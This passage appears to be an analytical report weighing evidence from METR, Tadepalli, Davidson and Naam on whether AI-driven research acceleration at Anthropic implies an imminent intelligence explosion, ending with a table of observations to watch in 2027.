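An average can also hide slow progress on the measure that a later prediction depends on. In February 2026 the AI Futures Project graded overall progress at 65% of the scenario's speed but uplift at only 17%, and the takeoff depends on uplift. Dividing by 17% instead of 65% would have moved the start of the takeoff from December 2027 to the summer of 2035. By November the same team thought AI's effect on research was five months ahead of the scenario, so neither date would have been much use in the meantime.

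### From faster research to superintelligence

This question became urgent when METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Cotra pointed out that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Lifland and colleagues thought that AI might well match or beat top experts at virtually every mental task before 2028.

Tadepalli had written an explainer that largely confirmed METR's findings, but by 22 November he had become uncomfortable with what people were concluding from them. He distinguishes two steps. First, AI becomes better than people at AI research, and then those AI researchers produce AI that is better than experts at nearly everything. The AI Futures Model treats the second step as a later milestone in the same process, so any evidence of faster research moves its forecast dates for both steps earlier.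 But people who forecast late dates mostly doubt the second step, which may need data from kinds of work that METR didn't study.

So METR's report gives them little reason to change their minds, unless they had expected AI to be poor at research for decades. In that case, they have lost one of their reasons for predicting a late date, even if the other still holds.

Tadepalli also doubts how much of the speed-up comes from AI. Researchers need computing power to run experiments, and METR didn't rule out that Anthropic had given them much more of it. In Ryan Greenblatt's model, software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Doubling the rate of progress takes 3.5 times as much research labour if computing power stays on trend, but only twice as much if the company also doubles computing power for experiments. A company whose researchers have become more productive has good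 reason to let them run more experiments. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), Tadepalli estimates that allowing for extra computing power reduces AI's share of the acceleration from METR's 80% to less than half.

His other reason is that the reported uplift looks too high. In the same model, if AI makes each researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic should prefer losing 91% of its computing power for experiments, or 98% of its researchers, to losing its best AI. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 30% of their team's computing power, or 40% of its people, to use the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this implies a speed-up of about 1.3 times. The comparison is a little unfair, because GPT-5.2 was already useful and the survey covered a different company, but the gap between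 7 and 1.3 is far too large for those differences to explain easily.

The weak point in his argument about computing power is that he infers the increase from Anthropic's incentives, and published figures don't settle whether it happened. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the company's spending at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, but that includes computing power used to serve customers, and fourfold growth every year isn't an acceleration.

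The best answer to Tadepalli's article is Davidson's *Updates from METR report* (2026), which was published four days earlier. Davidson breaks the feedback loop into three links and examines what the evidence shows about each.

- *Better AI provides more research labour.* Davidson thinks this link is much stronger than he had believed, because labour rose a lot while AI's scores rose by only about two years' worth of normal progress.
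- *More labour makes research as a whole more productive.* Here he has learned only a little. Progress doubled without faster growth in computing power for training, which counts against the most extreme view, that extra labour barely helps without more computing power. But computing power might still cap the speed-up at several times today's pace.
- *More productive research makes AI better.* This looks a bit stronger too, since some of the recent progress seems to have come from improvements being easier to find.

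Davidson answers people who doubt that AI caused the speed-up by arguing that something must have caused it. If AI provided less extra labour than METR thinks, then each unit of research effort must have produced more progress, which also strengthens the loop. He allows one alternative explanation, that hiring or the growth of computing power for experiments sped up as well. Tadepalli thinks this is what happened, so much of their disagreement depends on a number that only Anthropic knows.

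They are closer on the conclusion. Davidson calls his update towards an intelligence explosion moderate, says it could still go either way, and is less confident than *AI 2027* is. His three links also don't bear on Tadepalli's point about other kinds of work, because they concern AI research and general capability scores. Kokotajlo gives the usual answer to that point, which is that superhuman researchers would find ways to learn from much less data. They might, but METR's report contains no evidence that they would.

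### Observations that would separate the models

Three views remain in contention at the end of 2026. The first is that AI research speeds itself up and keeps accelerating. The second is that 2026 brought a single jump to a faster pace. The third is that AI research keeps accelerating but other work doesn't. Their predictions differ well before anyone can say whether superintelligence has arrived.

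| What to watch in 2027 | Research feeds on itself | A single jump | Other work lags behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's rate of improvement, if its research computing power stays on trend | Climbs well past twice the old rate | Stays near twice or falls back | Climbs |
| The most automated company's lead over its rivals | Widens | Stays about the same | Widens in AI research |
| AI's performance on messy real work | Catches up with benchmarks | Improves at a steady rate | Falls further behind benchmarks |

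The first row needs figures that companies have mostly kept private. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing some of them, including how much AI research is done by AI alone and how the company divides its computing power. Regularly published figures on the computing power used for experiments would directly test Tadepalli's explanation.

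On the second row, Tadepalli points to Google DeepMind, which caught up with its rivals on public benchmarks in late 2026 although its reported research automation looked more like OpenAI's than Anthropic's. This counts somewhat against the idea that automation now decides who leads. He acknowledges that Anthropic and OpenAI may still be further ahead with unreleased models.

Naam (2026) gives evidence on the third in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He compares extrapolated time horizons with data on the work AI does inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The time horizons in the original *AI 2027* scenario are more than 110 times too long for both companies.

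If the time horizon doubles every four months, a constant gap would only mean a delay of about 20 months, because a factor of 33 is about five doublings. But Naam finds that the gap is growing, and that OpenAI's internal figure rose much more slowly between June and October than either the scenario or the benchmark trend implied. If the gap is still growing at the end of 2027, fast progress on benchmarks will be weak evidence of when AI can do everyone else's job. If it closes, people who expected other work to lag will lose their best evidence, possibly years before AI can do that work well.
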